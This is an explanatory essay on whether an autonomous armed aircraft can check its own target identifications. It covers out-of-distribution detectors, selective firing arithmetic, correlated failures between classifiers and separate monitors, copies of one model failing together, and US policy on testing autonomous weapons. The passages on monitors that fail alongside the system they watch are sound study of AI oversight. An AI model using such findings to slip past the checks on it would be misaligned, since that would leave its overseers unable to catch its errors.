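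Engineers could not make this choice for a real detector, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar images. They also cannot rely on one choice for all unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues kept the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, one transformer became better at detecting those images but significantly worse at detecting textures and the photographs of plants and animals. Two other, more elaborate methods try to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, but they brought little or no improvement for the transformers.

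Detectors that use confidence also make mistakes, because confidence doesn't always reflect how familiar an image is. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network may reasonably be unsure which one to name even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about photographs of striped textures as about familiar images, and the detectors did no better than chance at telling them apart.

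With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, confidence also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar inputs across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections. The energy score and two other scores also averaged over 60%. Results were similarly poor for a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. At the same 95% setting, every score accepted at least 95% of the sentence pairs from one unfamiliar collection and over 80% of those from another.

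### Attempts to repair the detectors

To combine the two kinds of score, Li and colleagues put a confidence score and a Mahalanobis score on the same scale and added them. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on the other collections. A new object that produces the same features as a familiar one also produces the same class scores, because the network computes those scores from the features.

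**Ensembles and Bayesian methods** measure how much plausible networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks with more familiar training data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. They tested this by training the last layer of a network to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a bell curve to represent uncertainty about its weights. With more training data, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching an ordinary network's performance.

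The objection may be weaker for an ensemble of separately trained networks, which this test did not include. All the plausible last layers in the test shared the same features, whereas separate networks can learn different ones. These networks might agree on every familiar image and still disagree about a harvester, however much familiar data they were trained on. But the earlier experiment on bacterial DNA shows that ten such networks can be confidently wrong together.

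In **outlier exposure**, engineers train the classifier to be unsure about varied images from outside its classes, as in the noise training described earlier. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, using photographs from 597 other classes. It became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar objects, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also became less accurate on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, by more than 10% on the test sets they used.

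**An extra class.** Another of their networks learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "none of these" trained on cups and skyscrapers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, because they have more in common with porcupines. This result supports Rudner and Toner's objection to adding such a class.

Larger models and broader training help. With the confidence score, a small residual network accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images and 71% of textures, while the largest model in the comparison, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, accepted 56% and 48%. But on ImageNet-OOD, even this model's oracle had a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points, and the best of six practical scores did considerably worse.

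Large models may be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs partly because they have already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes in training. In a comparison of 54 networks, those pretrained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, but hardly more accurate on familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues also warn that the training data of large models may already contain the test cases. A good score then shows that the model can recognise those classes, but is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a new one.

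### Radar images of vehicles

Images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, are closer to the armed aircraft's task than photographs of cats are. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) used radar images of ten kinds of vehicle from the public MSTAR collection. They trained networks on some of these kinds and treated the others as unknown. One of their simplest detectors compares the pattern of features in a new image with those in the training images.

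The detector's performance depended heavily on the amount of training data. Its AUROC was 0.92 with 1,784 training images of five vehicles, 0.81 with 448 images and 0.53 with 90. The choice of unknown vehicles also mattered. With a quarter of the available training data, swapping the five known vehicles with the five unknown ones reduced the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66. A network trained on only three vehicles, with the other seven as unknowns, scored 0.91. Lee and Kim's proposed method, which uses differences between features instead of the features themselves, gave similar results with this detector.

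This makes thresholds hard to set. Engineers often choose one by testing the detector on a few unknown targets. Lee and Kim point out that the detector becomes less accurate as more kinds of unknown target appear, and that nobody knows in advance which kinds a battlefield will contain.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from the US Navy and Air Force, tested a harder combination of changes in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of vehicle, with heavy random noise added, and measured four of the networks in detail. Their detector rejects an image if it is too far from the nearest training image in feature space. The threshold should reject only 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range across the four networks.

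| Test images | Rejected as unfamiliar | Correctly classified among accepted | Correctly classified among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles without the added noise (1,345) | 48–92% | 83–99.9% | 92–98% |
| Real radar images from similar angles (1,345) | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real radar images from a steeper angle (114) | 82–96% | 36–100% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of household objects (7,200) | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
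| Pure noise (7,200) | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The last two rows confirm that inputs very different from the training data are easy to detect. The result for the steeper angle is the least certain, because it covers only two kinds of vehicle and each network accepted at most 21 of the images.

Both studies took their real images from MSTAR, so they provide little evidence about other sensors or terrain. On ordinary aerial photographs, the scores that Almansour and Tonguz tried were only moderately accurate. A system's uncertainty estimates may be less informative for infrared images than for colour ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a system that locates drones and estimates its uncertainty about their position. In infrared, that uncertainty was nearly the same whether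 the system had located the drone well or badly. Drone size did not explain the difference from colour images, and the cause is unknown. The experiment used only a known kind of target, so it did not test how the system responds to unfamiliar ones.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A classifier can correctly label an input that a detector correctly flags as unfamiliar. For example, the detector rejected about half or more of the noise-free images of simulated vehicles, but the four networks classified 91% to 99% of them correctly. One network was more accurate on the images the detector rejected (92%) than on those it accepted (83%).

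On real images from similar angles, the detectors made the opposite mistake. The least accurate of the four networks misclassified 417 of the 1,345 images. Its detector rejected 194 of these but accepted the other 223, and it also rejected 212 images that the network had classified correctly. The most accurate network misclassified 172 images. Its detector rejected 96 of these, but it also rejected 336 that the network had classified correctly.

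Rainey and colleagues conclude that detection is not a good proxy for how well a classifier performs. Across 50 networks, the share of images the detector accepted had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of the four sets of radar images, the real ones from similar angles. But comparing networks does not show whether a given network is more likely to be wrong on the images the detector rejects. On the same set, each network was wrong 1.6 to 2.7 times as often on rejected images as on accepted ones. The detector could therefore raise the accuracy of the remaining answers, though it also discarded many correct ones.

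Hodge and colleagues also caution against assuming that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe. They describe a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but a detector that responds to every visual difference may stop it. They suggest that an ideal detector would ignore changes that do not affect the task. To build one, engineers must know which changes matter, and that depends on how the classifier reaches its answers.

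The same difficulty appears when the unfamiliar condition is fog instead of a new object. Engineers generally want a classifier to recognise a truck in any weather, so they train it to produce nearly the same features with or without fog. Li and colleagues point out that this works against using those features to detect a change of conditions. If the training succeeds, the detector misses the fog, but this does no harm because the classifier still recognises the truck. Partial success is dangerous because the features look normal but have lost the information needed to identify the truck. Lehmann and colleagues suspected this kind of failure in their tests with simulated cloud.

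### Does a separate monitor help?

Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters and wrappers. A filter is part of the classifier, so it needs little extra computation, but its performance is closely tied to the classifier's. A wrapper is a second algorithm built around the classifier. Engineers can tailor it to the task, for example to catch familiar inputs that the classifier tends to get wrong.

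A wrapper may fail on the same inputs as the classifier, even though it is a separate algorithm and the review describes its predictions as independent. The review notes that all these approaches draw their training data from the same distribution. If the classifier and the monitor both learned from images without combine harvesters, their training didn't require either to learn what distinguishes one from a military vehicle. A monitor that uses the classifier's features depends on it even more, because it can't recover information that those features have lost. Bad labels can also affect both. The review cites a test of 20 detectors that were clearly less reliable when their training labels contained errors.

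Suppose a classifier labels 10% of harvesters "military", and a monitor accepts 10% of all harvesters. If the two mistakes are independent, both occur for 1% of harvesters. But if the classifier and monitor respond to the same wheels and metal edges, the monitor might accept 60% of the harvesters that the classifier mislabels. Both mistakes would then occur for 6% of harvesters, even though the monitor still accepts only 10% overall.

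To reduce the overlap, a monitor needs training data or signals that the classifier does not share. The review includes monitors that check a sequence of readings for consistency over time, compare a sensor's output with a prediction, or test whether a scene obeys fixed logical rules. The aircraft's monitor might measure a vehicle's length and speed by radar and reject a "tank" that is too short or too fast. Because this monitor would not depend on the camera image, an unusual paint scheme could mislead the classifier without affecting the monitor.

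Different sensors can still fail for the same reason. Heavy rain can degrade both a camera and a radar, and an opponent's decoy can copy a tank's size as well as its appearance. Engineers therefore have to test whether two safeguards fail together, using labelled examples of situations in which both might fail.

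## How much does a self-check reduce the risk that a weapon fires wrongly?

A self-check can cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong vehicle by a third or a half, but it may not reduce that share at all if the unfamiliar vehicles look enough like familiar ones. An aircraft in flight often cannot detect which of these situations it is in.

### The firing calculation

The armed aircraft classifies a vehicle, computes a self-check, and fires only if the answer is "military" and the check passes. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as a way for a system to "self-diagnose" likely errors and hand doubtful cases to a human expert, a more powerful model or further data collection. The aircraft may have none of these. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a scenario in which a drone deep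 behind enemy lines detects women and children near its target. The drone has no contact with its operator, so it must call off the strike on its own.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, judge such systems by the share of inputs they accept and the error rate among those accepted, both measured under the conditions of use. For the aircraft, that error rate is the share of strikes that hit a civilian vehicle:

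wrong share = [(1 − u) × p_F × e_F + u × p_U × e_U] / [(1 − u) × p_F + u × p_U]

u is the share of vehicles that are unfamiliar, p_F and p_U are the shares of familiar and unfamiliar vehicles that pass the check, and e_F and e_U are the classifier's error rates on each group. All of these are calculated only over vehicles labelled "military", because the aircraft never fires on the others.

Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 vehicles "military", 500 of them unfamiliar, and mislabels 2% of the familiar vehicles and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Without a self-check, the aircraft would fire wrongly on 190 familiar vehicles and 200 unfamiliar ones, or 3.9% of the total. Now suppose a check passes 95% of familiar vehicles and 30% of unfamiliar ones. (Many of the detectors described earlier accept far more than 30% of realistic unfamiliar images.) It passes 9,025 familiar vehicles, about 180 of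 them mislabelled, and 150 unfamiliar ones, 60 of them mislabelled. The aircraft now fires 9,175 times, about 240 of them (2.6%) wrongly.

If half the vehicles are unfamiliar, the same check reduces the wrong share from 21% to 11%. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar vehicles would leave the wrong share at 2% because such a detector does not reject the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs, as Liang and colleagues point out. The detector would reject all the unfamiliar vehicles, including the 60% that the classifier had labelled correctly.

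The check fails completely if the unfamiliar vehicles resemble familiar ones so closely that 95% of them pass too. It then removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so 21% of the remaining answers are still wrong.

| Unfamiliar share of vehicles | Share of these that pass | "Military" calls the check rejects | Wrong share without the check | Wrong share with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
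| 0% | Not applicable | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 30% | 8.25% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 21% | 11% |
| 50% | 88.5% | 8.25% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 21% | 21% |

The aircraft can measure only the rejection rate, shown in the third column. A jump from 5% to 37.5% is a useful warning, and a sensible designer would make the aircraft abandon its mission when that happens. But a rejection rate of 8.25% is as consistent with a wrong share of 2.6% as with one of 20%, and a rate of 5% fits both the safest row and the most dangerous one. The rejection rate depends on both the share of unfamiliar vehicles and how many of them pass, so one measurement cannot determine both. It also doesn't show the classifier's error rate on those that pass.

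Even the 95% was measured without a distribution shift. According to *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, abstention can improve accuracy after a shift, but the abstention rate is hard to keep at the level the designers chose. A rise in rejections may therefore mean only that familiar trucks look different in haze.

### Is a partial reduction worth having?

A fall from 21% to 11% would spare many lives, and refusing it for lack of a guarantee seems perverse. *AI in Weapons* similarly argues that there is a moral imperative to use what it calls "minimally-just" AI to make existing weapons comply better with humanitarian law, even though opponents can fool machine learning.

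The objection is right about a fixed set of encounters. A check that can only withhold fire never adds a wrong strike, and in the two examples it reduces wrong strikes from 390 to about 240 and from 2,100 to about 700. The number of wrong strikes falls by more than the share of strikes that are wrong, because the aircraft also fires less often. An aircraft that carries four missiles and searches until it has used them all does not get this extra reduction.

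The benefit also depends on commanders sending the aircraft to the same places as before. Rudner and Toner warn that uncertainty estimates must not create a false sense of confidence. Suppose a commander used to send the aircraft only where about 5% of vehicles were unfamiliar, and accepted that 3.9% of strikes would be wrong. With the check on board, 3.9% of strikes are wrong where about 14% of vehicles are unfamiliar. If the commander trusts the check enough to send the aircraft where even more vehicles are unfamiliar, a larger share of strikes will be wrong than before.

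### When the check passes the wrong answers

The calculation assumes that, within each group of vehicles, familiar and unfamiliar, the check is just as likely to pass a wrong classification as a correct one. The classifier misclassifies 40% of unfamiliar vehicles, so the calculation assumes it also misclassifies 40% of the unfamiliar vehicles that pass the check.

The true share of wrong labels could be higher or lower than this assumption implies. Of the 5,000 unfamiliar vehicles, the classifier mislabels 2,000 and the check passes 1,500. If those 1,500 all had correct labels, about 1.5% of all the vehicles that passed, familiar and unfamiliar, would be mislabeled. If they all had wrong labels, the share would be about 26%, which is higher than with no check.

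Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstaining can lower a network's accuracy on some groups of inputs. They tested networks that had learned misleading shortcuts on five datasets of images and text. Abstention improved average accuracy on all five. But on photographs labelled by hair colour, where the shortcut was the person's gender, accuracy on the network's weakest group fell as it abstained more. On pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the inputs raised the weakest group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, and the next weakest group's from 77% to 95%.

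The explanation uses each answer's margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. On the scale used for two classes, 50% confidence counts as 0 and 88% as 1. A threshold of 1 accepts right answers with margins above 1 and wrong answers with margins below −1. Suppose the margins of all answers follow a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold raises accuracy from 84% on all answers to 96% on accepted answers. In a small group whose curve is equally wide but centred on −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because most of the group's confident answers are wrong.

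The aircraft might use bare earth as a shortcut. If nearly all the military vehicles in its training images stood on bare earth and the civilian ones on roads, it could confidently label a harvester on a ploughed field "military". Jones and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training networks to be about equally accurate on every group, and abstention then helped every group. The engineers must know the groups during training to use this method, so it cannot protect a kind of vehicle they have not thought of.

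### The argument against self-certification

The calculation shows that a check can help without giving the aircraft grounds to guarantee how much. A more general argument has four premises:

1. The check uses the same inputs and the same training as the classifier.
2. A certificate needs a link between the test conditions and the field conditions.
3. The inputs alone do not establish that link.
4. Field labels arrive late or never.

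If these are true, the aircraft cannot certify its own error rate when it fires. It may still be right almost every time, since the argument concerns only what the aircraft can guarantee.

### Does the check add independent evidence?

Softmax confidence and feature distance share the classifier's inputs and training, and many of the separate monitors described earlier partly do. Even a monitor with different training data cannot recover information that a shared sensor never recorded. Just Security's *biases in military ai* gives the example of an infrared satellite, whose data contain no colours. If colour would show that a vehicle is civilian, neither the classifier nor the check can use it. The article also raises the question of how many training examples, if any, show children wielding sticks.

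Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that an error in one component of a weapon can have a domino effect on others. If the software that locates vehicles draws its box around a truck and half of the gun behind it, the classifier and the check both receive the misleading picture. Canal and colleagues avoid this complication in their surveillance drone example by assuming that the drone locates vehicles flawlessly.

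A second model from a different company could check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models had the same developer. A better second model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those it makes are more likely to match the first model's.

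Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may agree because some questions are hard, without any deeper dependence between them. Suppose two classifiers each misidentify about 5% of vehicles in clear weather and 80% in fog, and a fifth of the vehicles are in fog. Each then misidentifies 20% of all vehicles, so if their errors were unrelated overall, both would misidentify the same vehicle about 4% of the time. Because both do badly in fog, the figure is about 13%, even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of weather. The reason for the shared errors matters when judging whether the models are too alike, but it makes no difference to a vehicle in fog that both the classifier and the check misidentify.

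The premise does not hold for a monitor with its own sensor and training data. But that monitor's error rates also come from tests before deployment, so its reliability in the field still depends on how well those test results carry over.

### Could a certificate do without a link to the field?

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) presents the strongest challenge to the second premise, a method with a guarantee that holds for any change in the inputs, even one chosen by an opponent. The method takes n labelled examples from home and n unlabelled inputs from the field. It then chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst loss that could be implied by any rule, within a chosen class, that fits all the home labels. In the earlier example of engine heat, where the cut-off between civilian and military lies between 3.9 and 4.1,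 it would withhold fire on readings in that gap and answer everywhere else.

If a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs α, then on average

loss per field input ≤ α × TV + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

TV is the total variation distance between the home and field inputs, and d is the VC dimension of the class of rules. For a single cut-off on engine heat, d is 1. Suppose a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as an abstention, so α is 0.01, and the field is very different from home, with a TV of 0.5. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the bound is 0.005 + 0.003, or 0.008. On average, the aircraft gives wrong answers for at most 0.8% of the vehicles it sees, even though half of them may be unlike any it has seen before.

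Like the learners that could refuse a whole batch, this method still needs a single rule from the chosen class to give the correct labels both at home and in the field. Concept shift, as with the pickup trucks, breaks that link. The guarantee also requires a very large number of labelled examples when the rules are complex. If d were one million, reducing the second term of the bound to 0.01 would take about 7 billion.

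### Where could the link come from?

Earlier examples showed that unlabelled field images can rule out some explanations of a shift but usually cannot identify the true one. Liang and colleagues set their threshold using a labelled calibration set, but they do not address how engineers should build that set. The threshold would meet a target error rate in the field only if the calibration examples represented field conditions.

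*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that its users may deploy only if its classifier is at least 88% accurate. The paper assumes, for the sake of the concept, that this accuracy is known in advance from tests on datasets of known targets. An 88% score on those datasets applies over new terrain only if the vehicles there resemble the ones in the datasets.

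In some settings, people have good grounds for expecting test results to predict performance in the field. Rudner and Toner say that an anticipated shift is relatively straightforward to manage. Their example is a self-driving car from San Francisco whose engineers plan for snow before sending it to Boston. Canal and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that engineers could test a surveillance drone on calibration runs before deploying it. A gun that protects a ship against fast, low-flying missiles might have to distinguish only a few kinds of object, and radar would measure their speed and course directly. If the navy also closed the surrounding area to other traffic, its engineers could reasonably expect conditions in the field to match those in the tests.

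This objection is right about such weapons, but it does not show that they certify themselves. The grounds for trusting them come from people who know the site and control what enters it. Those grounds are weaker for weapons that can move more freely. A loitering munition, which circles an area before it attacks, may strike hours or days after activation and miles from its launch point, as the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes. The people who launched it would have to vouch for conditions throughout that time and area.

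More capable models could also reduce the risk, since broad training leaves less of the world unfamiliar. Better training could even help more than the check does. If it reduced the unfamiliar share from 5% to 1%, the wrong share would be 2.4% even if the check caught nothing, compared with 2.6% for the original model with its check. But past training data cannot include what did not yet exist. Kalai and Kanade give the example of signs of COVID-19 in lung scans, which were absent from scans taken before the disease appeared. An opponent can deliberately create the same problem for a classifier by building a new decoy.

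### What a weapon learns after it fires

The fourth premise is true of some systems and false of others. Canal and colleagues suggest that a system could adjust its self-assessment by observing the losses its decisions cause in use, or by asking for labels on the most informative inputs. This might work for their surveillance drone. If the drone follows a vehicle for an hour, its camera may record the vehicle driving into a barracks or stopping at a school, which would provide the missing label.

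A strike ends the observation and may destroy the evidence of who was in the vehicle. A loitering munition also destroys itself. Investigators might establish the facts later, but they often can't reach sites in enemy territory, and the strikes they can investigate are unlikely to be a random sample. When the check withholds fire, the aircraft may fly on without anyone finding out whether that was the right decision.

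A weapon can also learn from failed strikes only after the harm is done. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of strikes hit the wrong target, investigators would need to check the targets of 99 randomly chosen strikes and find no mistakes. If the true share is 21%, an aircraft that fires only four missiles has a 61% chance of hitting at least one wrong vehicle. Adaptive methods that need the true answer after each prediction cannot prevent those early mistakes.

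Human operators misjudge their targets too. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses two cases. In the bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, the intended target was fixed and known in advance. Over northern Iraq, American F-15s shot down two American helicopters. A controller on a radar aircraft was in contact with the F-15s but had not received information that he should have got from someone else on board. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. These cases show that people make fatal mistakes even with more information than a lone aircraft has, but they do not measure how well operators judge their own reliability.

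Replacing a crew with the aircraft could therefore reduce wrong strikes. If a crew is wrong in 5% of its strikes, whatever the conditions, the aircraft with its check does better as long as fewer than about 21% of the vehicles are unfamiliar. Choosing between them still requires an estimate of that share. Over Iraq, a better procedure could have prevented the mistake by passing on information that was already on the radar aircraft, but an aircraft out of contact cannot receive missing information from anyone.

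### Why copies of one model fail together

Suppose 100 aircraft each fly over a harvester of a new kind. If they carry independent models, each with a 10% chance of firing, they will hit about ten harvesters, and almost never more than 20. If they all carry the same model, there may be a 90% chance that none fires and a 10% chance that nearly all do. The average is about ten in both cases, but with a shared model the wrong strikes happen together on rare occasions. A commander who has seen only days without wrong strikes may therefore badly underestimate the risk.

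*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem for employers and banks whose models may all reject the same qualified person. It distinguishes errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the data. As with ensembles, training several models on the same data can reduce only the first kind.

Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is a harvester and the training set contains 1,000 random images. The chance that it includes no harvester is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If ten models each train on their own 1,000 random images, the chance that none of them sees a harvester is about 1 in 22,000, but if they share one set, the chance is still 37%. Reducing that to 1% would take a shared set of about 4,600 images. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires the amount of shared data to grow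 in proportion to log(1/γ).

Copies of a model are therefore poor witnesses for one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this with language models that answered forecasting questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.68. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth:

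N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents, this is about 1.4. Together they were 67.6% accurate, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. The correlation between image classifiers on different aircraft could be higher or lower, especially if they view a vehicle from different angles. But if one aircraft asks another running the same model to confirm a target, a "yes" may add very little evidence.

Sharing one model also has an advantage, because a correction could reach the whole fleet at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the harms of shared algorithms in hiring are smaller than critics suppose, partly because flaws may be easier to find and remove when every decision depends on one algorithm. But someone first has to discover the flaw, and the fleet keeps firing in the meantime. If it makes 20 strikes a day and investigators need five days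 to identify what each one hit, the fleet completes 100 strikes before the first result arrives, and at an error rate of 21%, about 21 of them hit the wrong vehicle.

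## What assurance has to come from outside the weapon?

An armed aircraft can check whether it is within the area and hours its commander has allowed, but it can't measure how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones there. People have to measure that error rate through tests before the mission and investigations after it, and they have to notice when old tests no longer apply. American policy already assigns most of this work to people, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

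### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. It does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version, described it as a set of requirements, Breaking Defense reported.

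The requirements aim to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not mean to target. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt to it. Testing must also show that the weapon completes each engagement within limits on time, area and other conditions that match its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Of these limits, the 2012 version of the rule mentioned only time.

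Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles. The armed aircraft would need both approvals. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing, but it removes the requirement that officials verify the test results before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, though it welcomed some added design constraints.

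The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and it assigns a department under secretary to oversee the development of minimum reliability thresholds.

These rules may have changed since 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September.

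### What a weapon can measure and what it must infer

In flight, the rule to stop or ask the operator works only if something on board detects that the engagement has exceeded its limits. Detection is easy for time limits and fairly easy for geographic ones. If an aircraft must stay within a 5 km circle and its position error is below 20 metres, it can turn back 100 metres before the boundary. Engineers can measure the position error without testing the classifier, and unfamiliar vehicles below do not increase it. An opponent can jam or fake the navigation signals, but a second navigation method on board may reveal the interference.

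Target identity is different. Suppose the classifier labels a combine harvester "military" with 99.8% confidence while the aircraft is in a permitted place at a permitted time and its self-check passes. All its computations indicate that the engagement is going as intended, so the aircraft neither stops nor contacts its operator. The rule protects the harvester only if the mistake comes with low confidence or some other warning sign.

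| Limit | What the aircraft relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Small errors that engineers can measure |
| Area | Navigation signals and motion sensors | Jamming or false signals |
| Visibility | A sensor for haze or rain | The classifier may also fail in clear air |
| Target identity | The classifier's label and confidence | New or disguised vehicles |
| Civilians nearby | A detector trained to find people | People hidden by roofs, trees or vehicles |
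| Its own error rate | Results of earlier tests | Field conditions that differ from the tests |

Engineers can sometimes set a limit that the aircraft can measure instead of one it must infer. If tests show that the classifier is wrong 1% of the time when visibility exceeds 5 km and 20% of the time when it doesn't, engineers can prevent the aircraft from firing when visibility is below 5 km. This reduces the risk from errors in fog, but it doesn't stop the classifier from misidentifying a harvester in sunshine.

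A tight limit on the search area can provide more assurance. The directive treats a "fire and forget" homing missile as only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target and the launch procedures maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will find nothing else. Suppose other vehicles are scattered at random, averaging one per 20 square kilometres. A missile that searches one square kilometre has a 95% chance of encountering none of them, but a loitering munition that searches 20 square kilometres has only a 37% chance. The missile's safety depends mainly on the operator's knowledge of where the target is, while the munition's depends much more on its classifier. The directive makes a similar distinction when it counts a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, as a specific target group that an operator can select.

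### What a test record can establish

The calculation that set a 1% ceiling on the error rate after 300 faultless tests works for any ceiling p. For 95% confidence, the number n of independent trials without failure must satisfy

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The right-hand side is close to 3/p for small error rates, so testers need about 3,000 error-free trials to support a ceiling of 0.1%. If one error occurs, they need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same ceiling.

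The trials must be independent. Suppose 3,000 video frames show only 30 vehicles, and the classifier gives the same answer in every frame of a given vehicle. The frames then count as only 30 trials, and if all the answers are right, they support a ceiling of about 9.5% on the error rate. For a firing rule, testers should also count only cases in which the aircraft would have fired. If it would fire at one test vehicle in ten, they need about 30,000 vehicles to collect 3,000 such decisions.

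The ceiling applies only to the conditions testers drew the trials from. Suppose a tenth of the test cases involve fog, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of those and none of the clear-weather cases. Its error rate across the tests is 0.1%, but over a valley where half the days are foggy, it is 0.5%. Testers can avoid this problem by setting a separate ceiling for each condition, but 12 combinations of weather and terrain would require about 36,000 trials. Even then, the ceilings would not apply to a thirteenth combination, or to a vehicle missing from all 12.

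Opponents add to the difficulty because they can act after testing ends. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but testers can include only disguises they have seen or thought of. The directive also lists decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure.

The memorandum of June 2026 sets a standard that trials cannot fully meet. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which testers can establish by sampling those conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can try some unintended conditions, such as a sandstorm or a damaged camera, and report the results. But they cannot randomly sample all unintended conditions, so they cannot bound the error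 rate there without making assumptions about what will happen. The department's own ethical principles are narrower, requiring that AI have well-defined uses and undergo testing within those uses throughout its life.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

A certificate based on trials lapses when the weapon or its surroundings change enough. Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Before the weapon is fielded, they must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data the weapon receives and the way people use it. This monitoring matters because the aircraft's own images and rejection rate may look normal after a dangerous change, as earlier examples showed.

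Software updates also make the old evidence less useful. The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, which is useful when a classifier has mistaken a harvester for a tank. But the 3,000 trials tested the classifier as it was before the update. Engineers can rerun the old test images in a few hours to see whether the update has damaged anything. If they used the same images to choose the update, however, a perfect score no longer supports the 0.1% ceiling. None of the images shows a harvester, so they also can't show whether the update fixed that mistake. Running 3,000 new trials at 100 a day would take a month.

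Commanders under attack may not have a month to wait. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. Under the order, approvers must reuse existing test results when another part of the government has already cleared a system and the commanders face the same threat. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should also weigh the risk of delay.

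Reusing test results saves time and loses little if the conditions are the same, but conditions can differ even when the threat does not. A system that recognised small drones over a desert may face the same drones over a city, along with birds, police helicopters and hobbyists' aircraft that were rare in the desert. Its test record would still show how well it recognised the drones, but would be a poor guide to how often it fired at something else. Much therefore depends, under such an order, on who decides whether a change is material and what evidence they use.

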